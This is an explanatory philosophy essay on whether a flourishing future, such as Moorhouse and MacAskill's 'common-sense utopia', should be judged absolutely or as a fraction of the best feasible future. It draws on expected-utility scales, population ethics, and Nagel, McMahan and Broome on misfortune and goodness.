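# Is a Flourishing Future a Failure If It Falls Far Short of the Best? Absolute and Fractional Measures of Success

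## What it means to score a future against the best one possible

There are two broad ways to judge how well humanity's long-term future goes. An absolute measure rates how good a future is, regardless of what else could have happened. A fractional measure gives a future's value as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly have reached. Often the choice between them makes no difference, since a ruined and miserable world does badly on both. The choice matters for futures that are wonderful to live in but have only a small fraction of the value humanity could have achieved.

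*No Easy Eutopia*, by Forethought researchers Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), gives the usual example of such a future, which it calls common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose from many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer.

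Suppose humanity reaches common-sense utopia around one star and stays there, when it could have had something vastly better, such as lives at least as good around the stars of billions of galaxies. Did the future go badly? The people in it might never notice a shortfall, and they would have little reason to want a larger society, since it wouldn't make them any better off. Yet MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures humanity could feasibly reach. Whether he is right and what would follow if he were are separate questions, but even stating the claim requires a way to measure the distance between two futures as well as rank them.

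### How a future gets a number

Most people would rank extinction lowest, common-sense utopia above it and the best feasible future highest. That ranking doesn't show whether common-sense utopia is almost as good as the best feasible future or only slightly better than extinction. Settling that requires a cardinal measure of value, which represents how much better one future is than another.

Moorhouse and MacAskill get cardinal value out of gambles. The method is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for a person's preferences, here applied to which prospects are better, impartially considered. Set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Now take some future F and look for the gamble that exactly matches it: a chance *p* of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise. The score of F is *p*. With B for the best feasible future, E for extinction and ∼ for "exactly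 as good as":

*v*(F) = *p* if and only if F ∼ (*p* chance of B, 1 − *p* chance of E)

A future that scores 0.1 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble would be better with an 11% chance of the best future and worse with a 9% chance. Gambles also give meaning to ratios between scores. A future at 0.1 is twice as good as one at 0.05 because an even gamble between the 0.1 future and extinction is exactly as good as getting the 0.05 future for certain.

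A low score is therefore a strong claim. Anyone who gives common-sense utopia 0.1 accepts that a lottery in which humanity dies out nine times in ten is no worse than that whole world guaranteed. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find this sort of thing obvious. If great futures are as narrow a target as they come to believe, they write, then we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the guarantee of many futures that would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". (Hoping for a gamble is not the same as choosing to take it. A person can think the gamble is the better prospect and also think it very wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.)

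The numbers 0 and 1 are a convention, much as 0 and 100 are for the freezing and boiling of water. Suppose a moral view comes with its own scale, on which extinction is at 50, some future at 60 and the best feasible future at 150. The score is how far the future has come from extinction, divided by the whole distance:

(60 − 50) / (150 − 50) = 0.1

Doubling all three original numbers, or adding seven to each, leaves the result at 0.1. The gamble gives the same result, because a 0.1 chance of 150 and a 0.9 chance of 50 have an expected value of 60.

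The scale extends beyond its two fixed points. A future at −1 is so bad that an even gamble between it and the best feasible future is only as good as extinction. A future at 2 is so good that a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the best feasible future for certain. Scores above 1 are possible because the "best feasible" future is one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, not the best conceivable one. Moorhouse and MacAskill place it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

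A percentile depends on whose probability distribution is used. If it were the reader's own, the threshold would change each time the reader learned something. In a footnote, the collected edition of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) uses the distribution of an imagined observer who is much better informed than anyone now alive but still can't predict chaotic processes. The percentile also depends on a moral view, so someone who prizes wilderness and someone who prizes happy minds will pick out different futures as the best feasible ones.

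Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, so flourishing aliens that humans never affect add nothing to humanity's score. Both end points of the scale are open to objection, and changing either would change every fraction.

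Moorhouse and MacAskill also name two ranges on the scale. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. A mostly-great future has at least 50%, which makes it at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They add that there is "nothing magical" about the mostly-great threshold. By the definition of the scale, going from 0.45 to 0.55 adds as much value as going from 0.1 to 0.2, or from 0.9 to 1.

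### What the scale takes for granted

None of this works unless a moral view ranks prospects in an orderly way, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy four axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
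- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B with C otherwise.

Continuity ensures that there is a value of *p* at which the future and the gamble are equally good. Independence lets us calculate a gamble's value as the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability.

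Reasonable people reject some of these. Someone might compare a small future rich in friendship and art with a vast one of simple bliss, and hold that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, because their goods are too different. That person rejects completeness and may have no single score for the small future. They might think it clearly better than a gamble with a 5% chance of the best feasible future and clearly worse than one with a 40% chance, with no right answer for a wide range of chances in between.

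Some people also reject continuity. If no gain could justify even a slight chance of extinction, then every gamble that risks extinction is worse than common-sense utopia, while getting the best feasible future for certain is better. No value of *p* makes the gamble exactly as good as common-sense utopia, so common-sense utopia has no score. And some philosophers deny that outcomes can be impartially good or bad, in which case futures have no impartial value to score.

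Moorhouse and MacAskill concede most of this. In the notes to *Better Futures*, they call completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leave for further work the questions of how plausible it is that many futures can't be compared and how much that would matter. They also cite Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete views still allow measurement with meaningful ratios. So if completeness fails, we may still be able to express some futures' value as a fraction of the best, but we can't assign every future a single number.

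The axioms concern which prospects are better, so they do not commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. A person can accept all four and still think that a promise, or a duty to people alive now, sometimes outweighs producing a better outcome.

### Linear and bounded views

The score of common-sense utopia varies enormously across moral views, and much of the variation depends on how much value additional resources can create under each view.

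On a linear view, the most value attainable grows in proportion to the resources used, so twice the galaxies can hold twice the value. The standard example is the total view in population ethics, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill count some 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score one twenty-billionth, provided the remaining galaxies wouldn't otherwise have gone to extremely good ends. Common-sense utopia, which they treat as confined to one solar system, would score far less. They put it at 0.0001 on an unbounded view in an illustrative table, but that figure only stands for "barely above zero" and is much too high by their own galaxy count. Size alone isn't enough for a high score on a linear view, because the resources also have to go to something close to their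 best possible use.

On a bounded view, value can't rise above some ceiling, whatever the resources. If the ceiling is low, one flourishing solar system might achieve most of the possible value, and the same table has common-sense utopia at 0.8 on two bounded views. But suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is already full of other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so in practice the view is linear again. Boundedness helps common-sense utopia only if the ceiling is on humanity's own contribution and is low enough to approach. In Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (2026), a recent bounded proposal, MacAskill argues that an experience adds less value the more very similar experiences there are, so a varied world can be better than a uniform one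 with the same total wellbeing. In his default version, value still grows almost linearly until near-duplicates become numerous, and each experience covers only a very small part of the range of possible ones, so a small society could be far from that ceiling too.

MacAskill and Trammell use the scale to define two quantities that come up in arguments about priorities. Surviving is the probability that nothing this century makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids this. Their product approximates the expected value of the future.

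### Three things "how well did it go?" can mean

Two hypothetical civilisations both live in common-sense utopia, and the lives in one are identical to the lives in the other. The first could never have left its solar system and has done about as well there as anyone could, while the second could have reached billions of galaxies.

Someone who judges the two futures by the lives in them should rate them equally, because the happiness, friendships and freedom are the same in both. An absolute measure is meant for this kind of judgment. Its natural zero is the neutral level, where a life or a future is neither good nor bad. Whether extinction falls at that level is a further question.

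Comparing each future with its alternatives gives a different result. On a linear view, the civilisation with one star to use scores close to 1, and the one with billions of galaxies scores close to 0. The fractional measure compares a future with the best one possible, but other comparisons can be made. Common-sense utopia, for example, is far better than the present day, even if it scores 0.0001. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse himself warns that talk of tiny fractions can make such a future sound barren, though its joys would be entirely real.

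A future's score doesn't measure how well people used their chances, which depends on what they knew, what they could do and how hard they tried. Suppose the civilisation with the galaxies spent centuries carefully preparing to settle them, then lost everything it had sent out to an accident nobody could have foreseen. Its score would be low, though its people may have done nothing wrong. Another civilisation might score 0.95 because it took a reckless bet on everyone's behalf and won.

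Moorhouse and MacAskill keep blame out of their definitions. They call a loss a "moral catastrophe" when a great deal of value is missing, and they say in a note to *Better Futures* that this needn't involve wrongdoing or widely shared responsibility. They are less careful when they write of opportunities "squandered", because squandering is something people do and can be blamed for. "Failure" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a result far below the best available or that somebody is at fault.

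## The case for judging a future by how far it falls short

Someone can think that common-sense utopia falls badly short without finding fault with the lives in it. Their complaint is that it lacks the people, experiences and achievements that a better future would have contained.

### Good that never comes about

On many moral views, a planet where a billion people live well is better than the same planet as bare rock, because joy, friendship and freedom are worth having. The thousandth settled planet has these things too, and its people don't enjoy their lives any less because 999 other planets were settled first. So if settling the first planet was worth something, leaving the other 999 empty is a loss of the same kind, and a much bigger one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future that stays in our solar system.

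The argument has three premises:

1. Joy, freedom and other good things make a future better.
2. Adding more of them improves a future just as much when there is already plenty.
3. The best feasible future would have vastly more of them than common-sense utopia.

If all three premises are true, the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future is vastly greater than the gap between common-sense utopia and a future with none of these good things. Most people will accept the first premise, and the third is largely a claim about what humanity could physically do. The second is controversial because someone with a bounded view can say that the millionth happy civilisation adds less value than the first, so one flourishing society may already have most of the possible value.

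Thinking about extinction makes the second premise harder to dismiss. If everyone died painlessly tonight, many people would count the loss of all later generations among the worst things about it, even though nobody in those generations would ever suffer from missing out. If forgone good counts against extinction, it is hard to see why it should stop counting when the reason for it is that humanity stayed around one star. With the illustrative score of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia, going extinct instead of reaching that utopia would forgo 0.0001 of the best feasible future's value, while reaching it instead of the best future would forgo 0.9999.

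Someone can resist this argument if they want humanity to continue without wanting there to be as much of it as possible, just as someone can want a language to survive without wanting everyone to speak it. For that person, extinction destroys something that common-sense utopia preserves in full. The argument from forgone good works against people who mind extinction because of all the good lives it would prevent, but has much less force against those who mind it because the human story would end.

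Accepting the argument can lead to startling conclusions. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if creating happy people is good and humanity won't use space to create as many as it can, this would be worse, by many orders of magnitude, than all the bad things that have ever happened put together. This also assumes that missing happiness and actual suffering can be compared on the same scale at roughly equal weight. MacAskill's personal estimate is that suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight, but a multiplier of that size doesn't change the conclusion if the missing happiness is billions of times larger. Avoiding the conclusion would require giving suffering a much stronger priority, or refusing to trade one against the other at all.

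The missing good might also be a matter of quality, with the same number of people living much better lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it, and Dostoevsky, who said much the same about the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. They doubt either man would really have made the trade, but their point is that two rather similar human brains could produce experiences that prompted such comparisons, and nobody knows what very different minds could feel. This version of the argument is easier to accept in one respect. It doesn't require anyone to care about people who never exist, because the people in common-sense utopia could themselves have been better off.

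### Shortfalls that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that contentment is weak evidence about what a society is missing, and they describe several ways a large loss could go unnoticed. They are replying to the objection that it may seem odd to say something went wrong in common-sense utopia if its inhabitants want nothing more.

The simplest way a future can fall short is in size, since a larger population wouldn't benefit the people who already exist. Most people today don't find it intuitive that adding people would make the world better, even if those people would be glad to be alive. A society can also miss a good because it has never tried it. Future lawmakers might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural or dangerous to public order, as almost every country now bans most recreational drugs. The society could be free and tolerant in every other way, and few of its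 citizens would know what they were missing.

In the most troubling case, people use sufficiently advanced technology to engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are highly satisfied with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "tragically mediocre circumstances". If these people said they were satisfied, that would mainly show that the engineering had worked.

By contrast, people ordinarily tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if only they had some particular thing, and once they have it they want something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a similar habit makes near-ideal futures look closer than they are, since each improvement would reveal more room for improvement. But they warn that discontent won't always reveal what is missing, because there wouldn't be any in the cases above.

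All this answers an objection, but it does little to establish the fractional view. Someone who prefers an absolute measure can distrust satisfaction too. If they think wellbeing includes knowledge, friendship and autonomy as well as pleasure, they can say that a world of blissful beings with no autonomy or growth is poor in absolute terms, without comparing it to any better world. Common-sense utopia is harder to criticise in this way, because its people are free, curious and wonderfully happy by stipulation. They could only be failing to notice that there might have been more good lives, or better ones. Whether that counts against their future depends on whether forgone good matters in the first place.

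### The present as a moral catastrophe

We already judge societies by what they could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill, for example, call today's world a moral catastrophe, by which they mean a very large loss of value. A few centuries of scientific and economic growth gave this generation the chance to create a flourishing world, but war, poverty and subjugation persist, and we keep tens of billions of farmed animals a year in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the animals' suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

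We judge a world partly by what it could have achieved. Millions of children die every year from diseases that are easy to prevent. Child mortality was far higher in the Middle Ages, but nobody then knew how to save most of the children who died. We judge our own world more harshly for its smaller share of deaths because we have the means to prevent them. If the same reasoning applies to the future, a civilisation with enormous power has to do enormously well before we can say it used its chances.

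Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to show that people with quite different moral outlooks can judge the world this way, by listing what each finds deeply flawed in the present. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Social conservatives see sexual licence and falling marriage and birth rates, environmentalists see the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. All these groups only have to think that the world has lost a significant share of what it could have been, not that it has got worse over time or that extinction would be better.

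But most of these examples contain something bad in its own right. A factory farm would be horrible even if nothing better were feasible, and so would a child's death. Anyone using an absolute measure can condemn both, and common-sense utopia has neither. So agreeing that today's world is a catastrophe gives us little reason to say the same of common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse proposes a fairer test in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which is to imagine our own world without any harm or pain. He says that what remains may still be only a tiny fraction of what a great future could achieve. Many people who readily call the actual world a catastrophe would hesitate to say the same of this one. A few items on the list, such as falling birth rates, come closer to pure shortfall, but people with other moral views tend not to regard those as problems at all.

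### Why the shortfall might be large

A shortfall of 5% would hardly be worth arguing about, but Moorhouse and MacAskill have several reasons to expect a much larger one unless people deliberately aim for the best future.

The first is scale. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be one 20-billionth as good as the best feasible future. Guaranteeing that society would therefore be exactly as good as a one-in-20-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

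Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others, so filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough. They suspect that the value of experiences is distributed very unequally, like wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, with a few cases far above the rest. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If value per unit of resources is distributed this way, a universe full of free and happy people could still miss most of the value that was possible.

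They make a different argument about bounded views. Suppose that the ceiling on value is so low that common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to it. Suppose also that good and bad things have separate ceilings of equal size, and that we add up each kind separately before subtracting the bad from the good. Now imagine a civilisation around every star humanity can reach that uses a tiny proportion of its resources, equal to one star system's worth, for bad ends. The good things bring its value almost to the ceiling of 1, but the bad things take away more than 0.5, so it ends up below half of the achievable value. On this kind of view, a future can easily contain enough good, but it is very hard to keep the bad small enough.

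They also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A population of happy, free clones would score badly on diversity, and that one low score would make the whole product low. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* similarly argues that a near-best future needs the right answer to every important moral question.

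In the version with five factors, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average value of a future is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future in this model at about 0.48. Dividing the unrounded average by that figure gives

0.031 / 0.48 ≈ 0.065

so the average future gets about 6.5% of the best. A few good futures pull that average up. A future better than three-quarters of all the others has a value of only 0.034, about 7% of the best, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half.

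The figure of 0.48 is the 99.9th percentile, but the essay defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th. The value there is about 0.64, and the average future gets about 5% of that. This correction makes the shortfall slightly worse but doesn't change the model's point that a future can do fairly well on most things and still lose nearly all its potential value.

### Misfortune that nobody feels

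The claim that something can be very bad even if nobody minds it has support from outside the debate about humanity's future. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) asked how dying can be bad for people when they are no longer around to suffer from it, and answered that death is bad because of the good it takes away. If he is right, a misfortune can lie entirely in the difference between what happens to someone and what could have happened.

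Nagel imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, and he is free from care. Most people would think this a terrible misfortune, above all for the man himself. His present condition alone can't explain the misfortune, because an ordinary baby in the same condition isn't unfortunate. Nagel writes that his decline is "a perfectly intelligible catastrophe" once we consider the man he was and the man he could be now.

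This case resembles that of people who have engineered themselves to be happy with very little, because in both, asking people how they feel will not reveal the problem. In a later version of the essay, Nagel makes the related point that we are unhappy to discover that friends have betrayed us because betrayal is bad, not the other way round.

But the injured man had an adult mind and lost it. A humanity that settles around one star and stays there has never had the other galaxies, so it hasn't lost them in the same sense. If the man's case strikes us as a catastrophe because of that loss, we can infer little from it about a civilisation that never had what it lacks.

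Other cases suggest that misfortune doesn't require a fall. Nagel mentions a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants. He hasn't lost any ability, but his life has gone worse than it could have. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan (1996) imagines a closer parallel, an infant whose brain damage stops all further mental development. The infant's abilities are normal for its age when it is injured. It is unfortunate because of what it had the potential to become, and the same complaint applies to a young civilisation that stops at common-sense utopia.

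To McMahan, though, losing an ability seems worse than losing only the potential for it. He also imagines Bertrand Russell after a stroke that leaves him with the wellbeing of a contented dog, and judges Russell more unfortunate than the infant, even if the infant would have grown up to be just as gifted. If the same is true of civilisations, missing out on a good future is bad, but not as bad as the destruction of an equally good civilisation that already existed. Fractional scores won't reflect this difference unless the moral view behind them treats decline as bad in itself.

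Nagel also thinks that every loss must be a loss to someone. Beethoven's childlessness, he says, may have been sad for him or for the world, but it wasn't a misfortune for the children he never had. By the same reasoning, it isn't a misfortune for the trillions of people who would have lived in other galaxies that they never exist. Nagel's account can cover the inhabitants of common-sense utopia if their own lives could have been better, and perhaps humanity as a whole if we treat it as a single subject with a history and possibilities. To count the missing people, defenders of the fractional view have to say that a world can be worse without being worse for anybody. Moorhouse and MacAskill think about value in this impartial way. Nagel's remark that Beethoven's childlessness might be sad for the world leaves room for the idea, but he doesn't argue for it.

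Even with an identifiable victim, we need to know which missed possibilities count. Nagel calls this the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always bad. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole. Keats's death at 25 seems tragic, while Tolstoy's at 82 doesn't, although Tolstoy would also have lived longer had he not died. The best feasible future is a very demanding standard, since it sits at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and we don't normally call it a misfortune to miss a one-in-ten-thousand piece of luck.

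McMahan raises much the same objection to an account of misfortune that compares people's wellbeing with what they could have had if born with the best mental capacities possible for them. He points out that if genetic enhancement could have given any of us greater capacities, the account implies that we are all unfortunate, which he finds implausible. He also observes that he isn't unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls as flies do, though he would certainly be better off if he could.

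Nagel gives less weight to what is normal. If people usually lived for a thousand years, he says, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are "it may just be a more widespread tragedy". A defender of the fractional view could likewise say that it may be a tragedy for humanity to stay small, even if almost every possible humanity does. McMahan also grants that he would be better off with the extra ability in his example. But he distinguishes how high someone's wellbeing is from how it compares with a suitable standard, so a dog can have fairly low wellbeing and still be flourishing. By the same distinction, common-sense utopia could lack an enormous amount of value without being an unfortunate future. Nagel's and McMahan's cases are good evidence that a shortfall can be bad even when nobody feels it, but much weaker evidence that the best feasible future is the right standard for deciding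 whether things went badly.

### Wonderful all the same

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many of the futures they would rank below a 60–40 gamble with extinction would still be truly wonderful, though phrases like "tragically mediocre" can make them sound more dismissive. MacAskill likewise writes that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still "fall radically short of what's possible". He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible future would look like, and that committing to a particular vision of it now would be a great mistake.

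So their position doesn't require pitying the people in common-sense utopia. McMahan notes in passing that a multimillionaire who loses a million dollars is harmed but not left deprived. Similarly, everyone in common-sense utopia could be very well off even if it lacked nearly all the value that humanity might have achieved.

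## The case for calling a flourishing future very good

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that his own way of scoring futures, as fractions of the value of the best, can make a wonderful future sound barren when the fraction is tiny. He calls this a potential "missing mood". Even a future with only a hundred-thousandth (10⁻⁵) of the value of the best could contain joy, freedom and discovery that far exceed all the good people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

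A future that scores 10⁻⁵ can be far from barren, even though its score is very close to 0, the score for extinction. The scores are close because the scale includes futures that span billions of galaxies, which puts anything much smaller near the bottom. Similarly, London and Paris are hundreds of kilometres apart but would share a dot on a map of the solar system.

### What a better alternative leaves unchanged

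People who prefer an absolute measure can argue as follows:

1. How good a future is depends on what it contains, such as happy lives, friendships and discoveries.
2. The fact that humanity could have had something better isn't part of what the future contains.
3. So that fact doesn't make the future any less good.

Some made-up numbers help here. Measure value from extinction, and suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 1,000 and the best feasible future 100 million:

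1,000 / 100,000,000 = 10⁻⁵

Now suppose astronomers find that humanity could have reached ten times as many galaxies, which raises the value of the best feasible future to a billion. Common-sense utopia's score drops to 10⁻⁶, but it is still worth 1,000, and nobody who lives there has lost anything. If it was good before the discovery, it is hard to see how the discovery could have made it bad.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good future either. Suppose a few thousand people survive on a ruined planet, and the best future open to them is another century of lives barely worth living. That future would score 1 even though it is poor.

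*The good, the bad, and the transitivity of better than* (Nebel 2018) discusses a "goodness principle", which says that if an outcome is good, any better outcome is good too. Suppose that, of the two civilisations in common-sense utopia, the one with billions of galaxies has slightly happier people than the one with a single star. The single-star civilisation's future is surely good, since its people live wonderfully and it did about as well as it could. By the goodness principle, the larger civilisation's future is good too, even though it scores close to 0 on a linear view.

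Moorhouse and MacAskill can accept all this. The argument only blocks the step from "a tiny fraction of the best" to "not good".

Some philosophers would reject the first premise. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value*, argues that a thing's intrinsic value may depend partly on its relations to other things. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes Johann Frick's view that the available options can change how outcomes rank. Suppose we can create a world where Afryea has a wellbeing of 5 and Beom-seok has 1. Frick thinks this is no worse than a world with Afryea alone at 5, if those are the only options. But if we could also have given both of them 4, he thinks leaving Beom-seok at 1 is unjust, which makes the unequal world worse than the one without him, even though Beom-seok's life is the same in both cases.

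Mogensen is sceptical, because the same outcomes could come about without anybody choosing them, and he finds it hard to see why their ranking should depend on whether somebody chose. Even if Frick is right, the unused option matters in his case because it gives someone in the outcome a complaint. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might have a complaint if their own lives could have been much better, but not about the empty galaxies, since settling those wouldn't have made them better off.

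### What "good" means

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil*, compares "good" with "big". A big flea isn't a big animal, so we can't tell what counts as big until we know what kind of thing we are describing. Geach thinks "good" always works this way. If so, a good future is one that is good as futures go, and we need a standard for futures. That standard is hard to set because we have no completed futures to compare.

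Many philosophers have tried to derive a standard for goodness from comparisons. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan proposed that "A is good" means that A's existence is better than its non-existence. On this definition, a future is good if having it is better than not having it. Brogan found "very good" harder to define, because people who use the phrase usually assume some standard without specifying it.

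Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa offered a more elaborate version in 1966, which Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets out and criticises. They start from "intrinsically better", meaning better in itself and apart from any effects, and define the other terms through it:

- A state of affairs is indifferent if neither it nor its negation is better than the other.
- It is good if it is better than something indifferent.
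- It is bad if something indifferent is better than it.

For example, most people would think it neither good nor bad in itself that the number of pebbles on the Moon is even. Someone being happy is better than that, so it is good.

These definitions need at least one indifferent state of affairs as a benchmark, because on a theory of value without one, nothing would be good or bad. Zimmerman is willing to assume that there is one, but he objects that on these definitions every state of affairs has to be good, bad or neutral. He considers a simple theory on which the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration. On this theory, the fact that Smith is pleased to intensity 10 has no particular value, because the duration is unspecified. The pleasure is worth 50 if its duration is 5, and 200 if its duration is 20.

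A fraction alone is incomplete in much the same way. If we know only that a future has 10⁻⁵ of the value of the best feasible one, we don't know how good it is. That future is worth 1,000 if the best is worth 100 million, but only 1 if the best is worth 100,000.

Philosophers still disagree about whether "good" can be defined in terms of "better". Gustafsson (2014), in *Neither 'Good' in Terms of 'Better' nor 'Better' in Terms of 'Good'*, argues that any definition of the point dividing good from bad in terms of "better" rules out some reasonable theories of value. Carlson (2014), in *'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, responded with new definitions that he claims avoid this problem, but Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, argues that they don't.

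Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that if we knew which things were better than which others, we would know all there is to know about goodness. He doesn't think goodness has an absolute zero, as width does. An electron has no width, which means more than that nothing is narrower. When we call something good, we usually mean that it is better than some obvious standard. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse.

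Nagel asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome replies that the question is almost empty, because dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and the only remaining question is which comparison people have in mind.

Whether common-sense utopia went badly seems to be the same sort of question. It is better than extinction, much better than today and, on a linear view, vastly worse than the best feasible future. If Broome is right, two people who agree on those comparisons and on the sizes of the gaps have no further fact to argue about, so neither could show that common-sense utopia is really "very good" or really a "failure".

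### Four standards for a good future

People who call common-sense utopia good should say what they are comparing it with. One possibility is extinction, which amounts to applying Brogan's definition to humanity's future. As Mogensen explains, this means comparing two histories of the world that share our actual past, one in which humanity dies out by a certain date and one in which it survives. Because the past is the same in both, the comparison doesn't address whether everything since the origin of life has been worth it. It covers every being that matters morally, including any wild animals that would go on suffering without us. Common-sense utopia, where animals hardly suffer, might therefore be better than extinction even on the view that only reducing suffering matters.

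Extinction is a natural comparison because it is a real possibility. But it is a low standard, because a future full of misery could count as better than extinction if it contained enough happiness to outweigh the misery.

More surprisingly, some views make it hard to show that even a flourishing future is better than extinction. Many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen, following Broome, shows that this neutrality can be "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out other changes. His example has three possible worlds:

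| World | Afryea's wellbeing | Beom-seok's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 6 | 1 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 |

Equal isn't better than Alone, because it only adds a happy person. But Equal is better than Unequal, because the same two people have a larger total and share it equally. If Unequal were better than Alone, Equal would have to be too. So Unequal isn't better than Alone, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living.

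By the same reasoning, the happy lives in common-sense utopia could cancel out whatever else was good about humanity's survival. We might then be unable to say that the future was better than extinction, even though everyone in it flourished. Most people will probably see this as a reason to doubt that happy lives are neutral. Someone who accepts that they are neutral can still call common-sense utopia good, but will need a standard other than comparison with extinction.

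They could ask whether the lives themselves are above the neutral level. Broome describes a natural way to find a zero for wellbeing, which is to imagine an empty life with none of the things that make a life go better or worse, such as pleasure and pain. A life has positive wellbeing if it is better than the empty one. *The Neutrality of Life* defends the related idea that life itself is neutral and lives are worth living because of the goods they contain. This standard suits the argument for an absolute measure especially well because it doesn't refer to what else humanity could have done.

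However, Broome doesn't think the zero of wellbeing settles whether it is good for a life to be lived. Someone who is unconscious from birth to death has an empty life, but we can still sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived. In his later book *Weighing Lives* (discussed in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*), he says an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some vague, positive level.

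Bykvist (2007) objects that a positive neutral level leads to the "sadistic conclusion" that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with good ones. For instance, if the level is 5, adding a hundred people at 4 makes the world worse by 100, while adding one person at −20 makes it worse by only 25. Bykvist would instead set the level where a life is neutral for the person living it. He accepts that this leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living are better than a large population of excellent ones.

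Common-sense utopia should pass on either proposal, because the lives in it are wonderful. The bigger problem is that this standard doesn't depend on how many lives there are or how far above neutral they are, so a single village of mildly contented people would pass. It is also unclear how the standard applies to a future in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people suffer terribly.

Comparing the future with today is easier, since we know what today is like. Moorhouse makes this comparison when he stresses that common-sense utopia would be wildly better than the present. But a big improvement can still leave things in a bad state. Current Affairs' *Better Does Not Mean Good* (2018) gives the example of students who owe at most $100,000 instead of $1,000,000. Their world is better, but it won't be excellent until nobody has to worry about debt. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching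 Betterness From Value*, suggests more generally that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most of what is good about the present. If it does, a future could be better than today without being very good.

Current Affairs argues that we should aim for an excellent world, not just a better one. A threshold of excellence would give "very good" a meaning that the other standards don't, and common-sense utopia, with its peace, freedom and abundance, would presumably meet it. But two people could agree about everything that happens in a future and still put the threshold in different places, and it isn't clear what would show that either was wrong.

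Extinction and the neutral level are not arbitrary lines, or are at least much less arbitrary than the others. It matters whether a future is better than no future, and whether a life has more good in it than bad. The neutral level may be vague, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Broome thinks the line between attractive and repellent things is vague too, and we can still tell that pandas are attractive. "Today", by contrast, is just the date when someone happens to be speaking, and nothing special happens when a society becomes excellent.

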